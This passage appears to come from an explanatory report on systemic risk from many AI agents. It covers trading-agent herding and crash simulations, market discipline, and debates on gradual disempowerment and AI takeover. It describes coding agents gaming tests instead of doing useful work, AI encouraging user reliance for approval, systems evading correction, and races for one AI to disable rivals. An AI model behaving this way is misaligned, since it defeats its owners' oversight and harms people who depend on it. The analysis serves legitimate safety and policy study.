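Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its trading program. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician updating the software in July 2012 missed one of eight servers. On 1 August, new orders activated old code on that server. The code no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough, and it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

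Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. The system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a large position building up at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The account involved had a $2 million limit, but Knight had no software to stop trading when the account passed it. Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

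Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the system at any time, but they had not diagnosed the problem and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it without a diagnosis.

### Why a thousand agents may count as three

The programs of 2010 belonged to many firms and followed different strategies. AI agents could add a further problem if they form a monoculture, meaning that many of them are built on the same few models or data and so make the same mistakes and react alike.

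Suppose many agents each estimate what a share is worth. As with the AI shoppers described earlier, independent errors largely cancel out and shared ones don't. We can measure errors in units that give each agent's error a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared size of the error. If any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the average error of *N* agents has variance

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*

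Adding more agents shrinks the second term, the part of the error specific to each agent, but not the first, the part they share.

| Number of agents | Variance if independent | Variance if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred agents together are about as accurate as 3.3 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.307). Adding another 900 agents built on the same models barely improves accuracy.

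Sharing a base model also raises the reserves that agents need against losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the capital needed per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at a 99% confidence level. One agent alone needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153 because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share one base model, each needs $782, about five times as much.

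However, two agents that use the same model don't always agree. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that trading agents facing identical market conditions often made different decisions, depending on how deeply they reasoned, how their designers had arranged them and what information they could use. This is a reason to measure *r* instead of assuming it is close to 1. But even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of having many agents, and agents that disagree on ordinary days may still agree in a crisis.

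### Automated wealth management in a crash

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applied this calculation to AI agents that manage people's savings. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's market view reflects its client's circumstances. The other 60% comes from the model. About half of that part (48%) is common to every company's models, and the rest is common only to clients of the same company. In September 2026 one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, and two users picked at random had about a 66% chance of using the same company. The correlation between two clients' agents is then

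0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

No matter how many millions of clients there are, their agents' views are equivalent to only about two independent views (1 ÷ 0.49). Spreading the clients evenly across a very large number of companies would raise that number to only 3.5, because all the models would still have something in common.

Kohli tested whether so few independent views could cause market-wide crashes by simulating a market of 20 large US shares, using price movements from 1990 to 2022. Each agent formed a view, chose a portfolio, ran an automatic risk check and traded. Half the agents sold shares when volatility rose above a target. Three in ten halved their client's shareholdings after a loss of 15% from the peak. Clients also consulted their agents more often after large market moves, so more agents traded on those days.

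Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The AI agents' effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of older automated advisers with identical views, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. The estimates behind this comparison vary a lot between runs.

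Surprisingly, these falls did not get worse when more clients used the same model. An agent usually buys a share it favors by selling another, so agents with the same opinions move money into particular shares without taking much out of the market as a whole. The whole market falls only when agents sell shares for cash at the same time, which the automatic risk rules made them do.

This also explains which changes reduced the crashes:

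| Change | Severe falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model companies | No measurable change |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Risk rules that vary between clients | 52% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading during heavy flows | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Slower trades, varied rules and a cap together | 63% smaller |

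The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Its cap restricted trading on fewer than 1% of days, whereas the strictest cap used alone did so on more than half. The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. When they reacted to volatility, varying their settings helped most, because agents with the same settings all sold in response to the same rise. When they reacted to losses, slowing trading helped more.

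Having several model companies did limit the damage from an error at one of them. When Kohli gave a falsely pessimistic signal to the agents of a company with 80% of clients, the market fell by an extra 1.05%. When the signal went to one of ten equal companies instead, the extra fall was 0.19%. When every company's agents received it, having several companies made almost no difference.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. In this model, the danger is greatest in a fast crash like the one in 2020. This group of shares fell about 40% in that crash, and adding the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, the agents made the low slightly less severe because they sold early and started buying again before prices hit bottom.

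These figures depend heavily on the set-up. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The other investors also cannot see the selling coming. In a real market, some might anticipate it and hold cash to buy, while others might sell first. A safety rule that is sensible for one client can be dangerous when millions of clients have the same one, and this result seems the most likely to carry over. The automatic pauses of 2010 had a similar effect.

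### Who buys when prices are falling

Every seller in a crash needs a buyer, so it matters which kinds of agent would buy. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded the first for steady profits, the second for rapid buying and selling (as a stand-in for a manipulator), and the third for following recent price trends, as many small investors do. The trend-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, while the manipulators had the fewest but longest. The profit-seekers had the most stable returns relative to risk.

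These results don't show that profit-seekers steady a market, because each agent trained alone and its trades did not affect prices. The results are also preliminary, since they come from one training run per set-up and the researchers judged the length of the bad spells by eye. One version of the profit-seeker learned not to trade two of the three currencies at all.

In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) worked out mathematically what could happen when such agents trade together. In the simplest version, each price change is the sum of random news and a push from the traders. Trend-followers push in the direction of the last move, while contrarians push against it. If the push is as large as a typical piece of news (one standard deviation), a fall is followed by another 84% of the time with trend-followers, and a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods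 on average. With contrarians, the chance is 16% and the average run is 1.2 periods.

Both markets have exactly the same volatility, so a regulator that watched only volatility couldn't tell them apart. In Kohli's simulation, annual volatility also barely changed, from 19.5% without AI agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, even though severe falls became much worse. Aldridge shows that a better warning sign is how often a price move continues in the same direction.

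Profit-seeking agents in this model don't bet against trends, because trends tend to continue and betting against them loses money on average. A trader also pays a fee. If enough others are following a trend, joining them is profitable, and this makes the trend last longer. Market makers are the agents that steady the market. They earn money by standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, and in one example they cut the average run of price falls from 2.62 periods to 2.00.

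But market makers also stop when their expected losses exceed what they earn. In Aldridge's example, all of them left once the money following trends reached 0.51 on the model's scale, and they didn't return until it had dropped below 0.21. A small increase in trend-following can therefore leave the market without buyers, and reversing that increase won't bring them back.

*CrashGym* (2026) tests AI agents in a simulated market where the market maker pulls back after a burst of selling, cutting its orders to as little as a quarter of their normal size. Traders whose losses are too large must then sell, which lowers prices and can force more sales. Because the designers chose the strength of these effects, the simulation can help compare how agents cope with a crash but can't show how likely a crash is.

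Aldridge's model leaves out the real-market traders who compare a price with one elsewhere, or with an estimate of true value, and buy when it looks cheap. Price moves in the cryptocurrency data also had no overall tendency to continue from one hour to the next. Bad hours clustered because volatility came in bursts. The model explains how a market of profit-seeking agents could run out of buyers, but there is little sign yet that learning agents have caused this.

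### Evidence that AI traders can steady prices

Language models may behave better than the trend-followers in these market models. Despite its title, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. The simulated market also had a market maker, and the language-model agents were built on one of three Claude or Gemini models. These agents could see when the price was wrong and traded to correct it.

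Random traders are easy to beat, though, and agents that know the true value have a good reason to buy when the price drops below it. Comparing agents with people is a stricter test. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compared language models with people in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices, and found that the models' markets converged less well on the competitive price than human markets did.

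*Machine Spirits* (2026) notes that several earlier experiments suggested language models would dampen price swings, particularly compared with people and when nothing from outside disturbed the market. It suggests that those experiments may have pointed this way because they included too few kinds of agent. When different kinds traded together, prices in identical set-ups sometimes settled at the true value and sometimes went through one bubble after another.

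Variety among agents therefore doesn't guarantee stability. It can make them less likely to sell all at once, as the varied risk rules did in Kohli's simulation, but it can also do harm if some agents chase trends and others learn to profit by doing so first. A single run is also weak evidence of how such a market behaves, since the next may end quite differently.

### What the Bank of England expects

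In May 2024, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading agents could worsen market volatility or collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. That October, Breeden said in *Engaging with the machine* that firms' models might crowd into the same trades, but did not yet see a need to change how the Bank regulates individual firms. A year later, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

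The Bank began testing for this problem in 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes an April letter in which Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. In her June speech, Breeden said that agents responding similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives had drifted. She said the question for financial stability was now both whether firms use models well and whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which design features of agents lead to herding.

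Hall repeated the warning in November and added that agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Business Quarter reports that the committee's assessment that month considered agents at different institutions responding to similar information.

These warnings describe what could happen if firms give agents more authority. Since trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for low-risk work, the Bank has few real trading agents to observe. Its concern is consistent with the simulations and with what happened in 2010, but it isn't separate evidence that AI trading has made markets more fragile.

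### Whether human owners can act in time

People could not have intervened during the fastest part of the 2010 crash, because nobody can notice a problem, work out its cause and choose a response during a 15-second fall. The exchange's automatic halt acted in time, and it worked partly because human and automated buyers could return once it had interrupted the selling. People helped afterwards by deciding which trades to cancel.

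Knight's staff had forty-five minutes to disconnect the faulty program, which should have been enough, but they spent the time looking for the cause while the losses grew. An owner who had decided in advance to disconnect first and investigate later, or who had set the program to stop automatically at the account's limit, would probably have lost far less. More capable agents could spot the fault sooner, though an owner would then depend on a second program to judge the first.

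Kohli's crashes unfold over days, so clients have plenty of time to act, but they may see no reason to. Each client's agent is cutting risk after a loss, as the client wanted, and the client can't see that millions of others are selling for the same reason. A single client who overrides the agent and keeps the shares takes on more risk without stopping the crash.

Switching an agent off during a crash can make things worse for everyone else. If the agent was selling, the market loses a seller, but if it was a market maker, the market loses a buyer when it most needs one. An owner who has full control of an agent, and uses it quickly and sensibly, can therefore still add to the crash. The human decisions most likely to help are made beforehand, such as how fast an agent may sell, what loss makes it stop, and whether its rules differ from everyone else's. No single owner can check whether the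 rules differ, because other owners keep theirs private.

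## Judging whether competition keeps AIs in line or pushes people out of decisions

An owner who sets an agent's limits in advance still has to check now and then that those limits work. One view is that competition helps the owner with this, because an agent that wastes money earns less than its rivals and the owner gets rid of it. The opposite view is that an owner who stops to check loses business to one who doesn't, so people hand more and more decisions to their agents to keep up.

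### How a market can restrain a wasteful agent

Replacing a bad agent works only if the owner can tell that it is bad. In Anthropic's staff market, the people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a kind of restraint that doesn't depend on replacing anyone. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines many small firms that each own some computing capacity and let an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent can do useful work, or it can divert capacity to a task its owner doesn't want. For example, a coding agent might work on passing tests without writing software that does what the firm needs. The owner knows the agent has an incentive to do this but can't prevent it.

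The agent chooses the split that maximises

*m* × Π(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

where *a* is the capacity it uses for useful work and *b* is the capacity it diverts. Together they make up the firm's whole capacity, *A*. Π(*a*) is the firm's profit, and *m* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep once it allows for disasters that hit every firm at once. *f*(*b*) is the agent's score on the unwanted task. Each extra unit diverted adds less to the score than the one before:

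*f*(*b*) = ψ × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and a smaller *b*₀ means that the gains from diverting tail off sooner. An agent that diverts anything will do so until

*m* × Π*ₐ* = ψ ÷ (*b*₀ + *b*)

Π*ₐ* is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work. The left side is the firm's expected gain from that unit, and the right side is how much the agent's score would rise if it diverted the unit instead. If the left side is larger even when the agent diverts nothing, the agent does only useful work. An agent can therefore have a goal its owner would dislike without ever acting on it.

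Wages affect this choice because useful computing and human labour work together in the model. Suppose every agent halves its useful work. With the numbers in Pinter's main example, output falls by 13%. Firms now want fewer workers, but the number of workers hasn't changed, so the wage falls by 13% too. The extra profit from one more unit of useful computing rises by 74%, which gives the agents a reason to go back to useful work. Most of this rise happens because useful computing has become scarcer inside each firm, which would raise the extra profit by 59% even if the wage stayed the same. The lower wage accounts for the rest.

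This restraint works only because the agent cares about profit as well as its score. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages. The model also leaves out the kind of discipline people usually have in mind, because owners can't switch to a rival supplier's AI. Pinter suggests studying such switching in later research.

### Why low and high diversion can both last

Diversion at one firm can hurt others, for example if an agent's unauthorised actions damage systems that many firms share. Pinter assumes that the chance of a common loss is

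*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*)

where *X* is the total capacity that all agents divert and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it. If the loss happens, each firm keeps only a fraction ρ of its income, so *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

A common loss destroys profits but doesn't change the agents' scores. A coding agent that passed a test today keeps the credit even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income from the software. So as diversion rises, *m* falls, profit counts for less in the agent's choice, and the agent diverts more. This feedback weakens the restraint that comes from wages and scarcity, and can overwhelm it.

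In the main example, three levels of diversion are then self-consistent. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Equilibrium | Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Share of profit firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 14% | 86% |
| Middle | 35% | 83% | 18% |
| High | 87% | 99% | 2% |

If agents expect little diversion, they expect their firms to keep most of their profit, so useful work is worth doing and they divert little. If the same agents expect a great deal of diversion, they expect profits to be nearly worthless, so they chase their scores and the disaster becomes almost certain. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small error in their expectations leads them further away from it.

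These numbers are deliberately extreme, since a common loss here destroys 99% of output. To get more plausible ones, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, how much capacity agents would divert in a world of 10,000 software firms and how bad the shared risk would be. Their central answers gave a single equilibrium every time, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of common loss over a year. Shared risk hardly increased diversion. But these are guesses from the same kind of system whose conduct is in question, and the low diversion mostly reflects what the models were asked to supply. Two of the 36 scenarios they produced had a chance of common loss of 68% or more.

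Many firms may also rely on one supplier whose AI controls all their agents. In another version of the model, such an AI has an extra reason to divert capacity, because holding back useful work lowers the wages that all its clients pay. It also has an extra reason not to, because its clients bear more of any common loss. Either effect can be larger, so having fewer independent agents doesn't clearly increase or reduce diversion.

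### Why more checking may not help everyone

Pinter lets owners pay for checks on their agents, such as hidden tests, that make the unwanted score harder to earn. More checking reduces diversion but doesn't always leave people better off overall.

A firm that checks its agent more gets more useful work from it and earns more. But if every firm does this, they all want more workers and the wage rises, which makes useful work less profitable and leads the agents to drift part of the way back to diverting. The checks therefore deliver less than each owner expected, because each took the wage as given. Without shared risk, owners would spend slightly too much on checking. When risk is shared, one firm's checks also protect all the others, a benefit its owner has no reason to count. Whether firms check too much or too little depends on which effect is larger.

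Moving a little money from computing capacity to checking works better. The firm has less capacity but wastes less of it, so useful output doesn't fall, and the lower diversion makes a common loss less likely. Owners in the basic model buy too much capacity anyway. In one example, the best amount for people overall is 14% less than the market installs. (This can reverse with two industries, because growth in one can make useful work in the other more valuable.)

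These results count against the idea that competing firms always check too little. But checking in this model costs only money. People who hold the second view worry that a firm will lose customers if it pauses to review a decision, and the model leaves out that risk.

### Profit as a stand-in for what people want

Even where market discipline works well, it can only push agents towards profit. Profit is one of the easily measured targets in the scenario Hanson criticised, from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The scenario depends on people losing the ability to correct such targets.

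Machine learning is much better at pursuing measurable goals than other goals, because training needs a score. In this scenario, a gap between the score and the real aim does little harm at first, because people notice it, improve the measure and forbid the worst tricks. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer find the gaps by reasoning, so they use AI for that too, and that AI also needs a measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems that are each good at reaching their own targets resist anyone who tries to change course.

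This could happen without anything looking wrong. In the discussion of the post, Christiano said that AI systems could probably learn to avoid anything that would look bad on video, such as killing people. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand. In the more violent second part of the story, about systems that seek influence, a military leader might give an order and find that nothing obeys it.

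Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, replied that the stage in between is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano largely accepted that the slow stage could be short, perhaps about a year. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

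Shulman's point makes the slow story less likely to last, but it doesn't make it safe. It makes it more important to notice the problem early, while people can still correct it, and they are least likely to notice when every measure they look at is improving. Pricing agents have already shown this on a small scale, since a shop owner whose agent has stopped competing sees only higher profits.

### Firms that trade mainly with one another

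In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition could push people out of decisions without any single AI or person intending it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web" of automated firms.

The scenario begins with software that advises managers and turns out to manage staff well by itself. Firms that use it heavily make decisions and deals faster, and those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another, since they are the quickest partners. One of them builds software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous payments.

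People still do well at this point because goods are plentiful and very cheap. That also makes the firms hard to challenge, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The firms move to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their own firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

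Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. In the bank version, some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The story ends the same way each time. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads, even if one of them wanders off for a while. If that is right, aligning or shutting down one AI company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

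The stories can show only that such a path is coherent. In the discussion that followed, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humans died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

### Why a loyal firm would harm its own shareholders

Christiano's main objection to Critch was that the story seems to need disloyal AI after all. A firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then give the shareholders the proceeds. If food or clean water became scarce, it would put as much effort into securing them as it had into building factories. If competition were driving all the firms towards disaster, a loyal AI chief executive could tell the board. Christiano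 asked at what point such a firm would start using its resources against its owners.

Critch replied that it would happen through permissions the board itself had given. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to make sure it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the firm down and rivals get ahead, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the firms slowed down, but the boards never manage to agree on it.

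Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. If each of many successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. This arithmetic holds only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of a misaligned one. In his view, solving the ordinary problem of making an AI serve its owner would therefore prevent Critch's scenario.

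Christiano and Critch disagree less than they seem to, since both think that an AI nobody checks may drift. Christiano would fix the AI, while Critch would fix the competition that stops people from checking it. The cost of a check matters a great deal. Suppose two firms each earn £10,000 a week when both review their agents' deals. A firm that stops reviewing loses £3,000 a week on bad deals, but its speed wins £5,000 of business from a rival that still reviews. The first figure in each cell is firm 1's weekly profit.

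| | Firm 2 reviews | Firm 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reviews** | £10,000, £10,000 | £5,000, £12,000 |
| **Firm 1 doesn't** | £12,000, £5,000 | £7,000, £7,000 |

Each firm earns more by not reviewing, whatever the other does, so both stop and both end up £3,000 worse off. If the bad deals cost £6,000 instead, a firm that stops reviewing while the other continues earns £9,000 rather than £10,000. If the other firm doesn't review, a firm earns £4,000 by stopping too and £5,000 by reviewing. Both firms therefore keep reviewing, without an agreement or a regulator to make them.

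Competition therefore supports checking when a firm's own losses from bad decisions are larger than the business it wins by being quick, as with a trading firm that could lose hundreds of millions of pounds in an hour. It undermines checking when speed is worth more, or when the losses fall on somebody else or arrive years later, as when a firm's agents slowly use up a shared water supply. Better agents won't solve this problem if they do exactly what the firm asks.

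Christiano also argued that firms which care about people needn't fall far behind. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. It would fall by about a third if wealth grows in proportion to saving. Either way, the owner could afford to look after people for a very long time. Critch answered that the early advantage comes from faster decisions as well as higher saving, and could be much larger.

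Shulman thought governments would step in well before the end of Critch's story. The United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's output, and they have regulated firms over far smaller dangers than extinction. Their leaders would have AI advisers too, and if those advisers were at all honest, they would warn of the danger. This is a good answer to the most extreme ending, but it is less convincing against a slow loss of influence, because an adviser would never have an emergency to report. Critch expected the changes to be subtle enough that leaders never met to discuss them.

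### People who own no shares

Christiano's question was about shareholders, but most people's main economic stake is their job. A firm can serve its owners perfectly while no longer needing its workers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A firm that needs skilled workers has to offer them something. A state that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and a culture whose stories and music come from people will tend to reflect what people care about. If AI can do all this work, the reason to look after people weakens, even though nobody has voted for that change.

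Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without any AI rebelling or seizing anything. The explicit ways of keeping control also weaken, because people with less income buy less, and voters may find it harder to direct a state that no longer relies on them. In their account, competition speeds this up because firms that insist on strict human oversight lose out to those that don't.

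In Pinter's model, AI can behave better while workers do worse. When Pinter reduced the share of tasks that still need people from 65% to 55%, useful work became more rewarding for the agents, and diversion fell from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. Output rose by 5%, but wages fell by 11%. Someone who looked only at whether AI was wasting its owners' money would have seen an improvement.

The argument has weak points. A state could tax the owners of automated firms and share out the money, and Christiano noted that taxes already move far more from people who save a lot to people who save little than his example would require. People could also keep their votes after they had lost their jobs, and use them. Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument rather than measurements, so it doesn't tell us how much of people's influence comes from being needed and how much from laws that would survive without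 it. (Formal models of lost bargaining power try to make this more precise.)

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, points out that these accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. But building AI requires chip factories, power stations and considerable political order. If automated systems damaged these, progress might stall and give people time to recover some control. If the systems kept all this running smoothly, people would have fewer reasons to object.

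### Whether people are already checking less

People can stop checking without any competition. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models someone who takes advice from an AI that can't act by itself. The example is driving directions. They are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later the driver can't find the way alone. Oberman describes how reliance changes from one round to the next:

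next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Reliance is the share of decisions in which the person simply follows the advice. η is how much each message adds to it, and δ is how fast it fades. With η at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, someone who starts with no reliance and asks for advice once a week would follow it 44% of the time after 12 weeks and 80% after a year.

An AI that is rewarded for approval may have a reason to encourage this reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, such an AI does best by just answering the questions if it deals with the person for 15 rounds. If it has 16 rounds, it does better by building up reliance first. A test that covered only short conversations would miss this behavior. However, the model is not based on data, and it doesn't account for people learning from advice and making a better plan of their own. Following good advice more often may also be sensible.

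The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on competition and checking is mostly indirect. Non-technical staff at Anthropic had begun to hand some of their monitoring to software because reading everything their agents produced would have taken too long. Anthropic is in one of the most competitive industries, so this fits the view that competition pushes people out of decisions fairly well. But those staff were changing how they checked, and software might catch more than a tired person would. Breeden's remark that people can't realistically approve every action also supports that view, although it is a judgement about what will be practical, not a measurement.

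In finance, by contrast, competition hasn't yet pushed people out of decisions. Large trading firms compete over fractions of a second and still don't let AI decide trades by itself. But they are also the firms most likely to hold out, because a mistake could lose them a lot of their own money and regulators are watching them. Businesses that lose less from mistakes and have less supervision would be a better test.

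Settling the question would require comparing how much the same firm checked before and after its rivals sped up, and none of this evidence does that. Counting how often staff overrule an agent wouldn't be enough, since they may overrule it less because it has improved. A firm could measure how well its staff check by occasionally slipping known errors into the agent's work and recording how many they catch.

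## Judging whether the balance of power between AIs lasts

An owner who checks an agent's work has some protection from that agent, but none from a rival's agent that has become far stronger. The arrangement works only while several AIs, or their owners, stay separate and roughly equal in power. It can end if one side wins or the rivals join forces.

### How much a head start is worth

In most accounts of one AI winning, the leader uses its abilities to improve itself and pulls away from the rest. How far it pulls away depends on how quickly capability doubles, where capability could mean, for example, the amount of useful research an AI does in a week. If all the rivals improve at the same rate, the leader's advantage over the next one is

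advantage = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

A three-month lead could mean a slightly better product or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 90 times (2^6.5) as capable.

The formula assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. If improvement gets harder and doublings take longer, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Suppose an AI's capability starts at 1 and rises by 1 every month. When a rival three months behind starts at 1, the leader is at 4, or four times as capable. A year later the rival is at 13 and the leader is at 16, about 1.2 times as capable. If instead each doubling comes sooner than the last, the advantage keeps growing until something stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

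Some indirect evidence points to diminishing returns. Language models improve slowly as developers add computing power, and each gain takes more of it than the last. Training a new model has commonly taken months, and building data centres and power stations takes longer. A three-month lead gives little advantage if a single round of improvement takes three months. But an AI could also improve the software around a model without retraining it, which would be much faster, and nobody yet knows how much improvement that can bring.

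Close races also favour a balance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a group that forecasts AI, begins by noting that several American companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In the story, the two runners-up are one month behind. That gap would make the leader about 1.1 times as capable as the runners-up if capability doubled every six months, and 4.5 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks.

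### Whether attack is easier than defence

A more capable AI still has to turn its lead into control over the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (a different Goldstein from the economist who studied AI traders) model this as a race. The first AI that is able to attack prepares to disable its rival permanently, while the rival tries to finish its defences in time. The rival starts later, so the leader wins if

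attack time < lag + defence time

The time the AIs took to become this capable doesn't affect the outcome, as long as it was the same for both. If the rival starts 90 days after the leader and needs three days to prepare a defence, it survives only if the leader's attack takes more than 93 days to prepare. The rival can therefore lose because it started late, even if it is much better at defending than the leader is at attacking.

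Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use probabilities. In one example, they expect an attack to take about 30 days, a defence about three and the lag to be about 15, with a few days' uncertainty about each. The chance that the leader wins, ending the balance of power, is then about 0.3%. If the lag is 30 days instead, the chance rises to about 75%.

Computer security shows why it's hard to say whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender blocks the attack only if both found the same flaw, which has a 1% chance. If the defender finds and fixes 90 flaws, it has a 90% chance of blocking an attacker who finds one, but only a 58% chance of blocking an attacker who finds five. Defence is effective only when the defender has found nearly every flaw. More capable AI could help defenders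 do that, but a leader with better AI would also find flaws that its rivals had missed.

In the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can and nobody else steps in. In practice, weaker rivals could unite against it. Suppose there are four equally strong rivals and their strengths add up. A leader 1.4 times as strong as each rival is weaker than any two together, but one 90 times as strong could defeat all four. Coalitions can therefore contain a leader that pulls ahead slowly, but not one that makes a sudden jump. Coalitions also don't form automatically. The second- to tenth-strongest countries together could probably overpower the strongest, but they rarely try.

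Fear of losing the balance of power can start a war. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that a state that believes a rival's AI will soon take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if such a takeover is impossible.

### Slower ways for one side to win

An owner can also pull ahead without attacking anyone. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and reinvest everything they earn, but one has better agents and earns 15% a year while the other earns 10%. After 20 years the first has 1.15²⁰ ÷ 1.10²⁰, or about 2.4 times, the wealth of the second. That is a large gap, but it doesn't give one owner control over the other. If ten owners started equal and only one earned 15%, that owner would have 21% of the total after 20 years and just over half after 50.

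Such a gap in returns probably couldn't last for decades. In Anthropic's staff market, the better model got better prices, but anyone who switched to it would have got them too. Rivals can also imitate or steal a successful agent. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same forecasters, China's leading AI company stays in the race by stealing an American model. An owner keeps the advantage only by keeping the best agent to itself. A company that builds models can do this by using each new one internally before selling it, as the leading American company does in that scenario.

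Copying also removes one of the limits on how large a successful firm can grow. A firm with one brilliant trader can't hire a thousand more just like them, but it can run a thousand copies of an AI. Large human organisations also slow down because staff pursue their own interests and information gets lost between departments. If copies of an AI shared goals and could exchange information quickly, the firm that owned them might grow well beyond the size at which a human firm would struggle.

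If rivals all buy the same successful agent, the gap between owners shrinks, but they all come to depend on its supplier. A thousand firms could have a thousand different owners and only three model suppliers. No owner would dominate, but a supplier could change how hundreds of agents behave or cut them off, so counting owners alone would make the balance look safer than it is. Customers can protect themselves by switching if another supplier has a model that is nearly as good and they have kept the staff and software needed to move.

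Governments may concentrate AI on purpose. In *AI 2027*, American officials plan to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to the leader, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In the 2026 scenario, two companies merge to catch up with the leader, and the president then forces the leader to sell most of its computing power to the merged firm. These events are invented, but they are plausible because they don't require an AI to seek power, only that people who fear a foreign rival decide to give up the balance of power at home.

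### Why AIs might join forces

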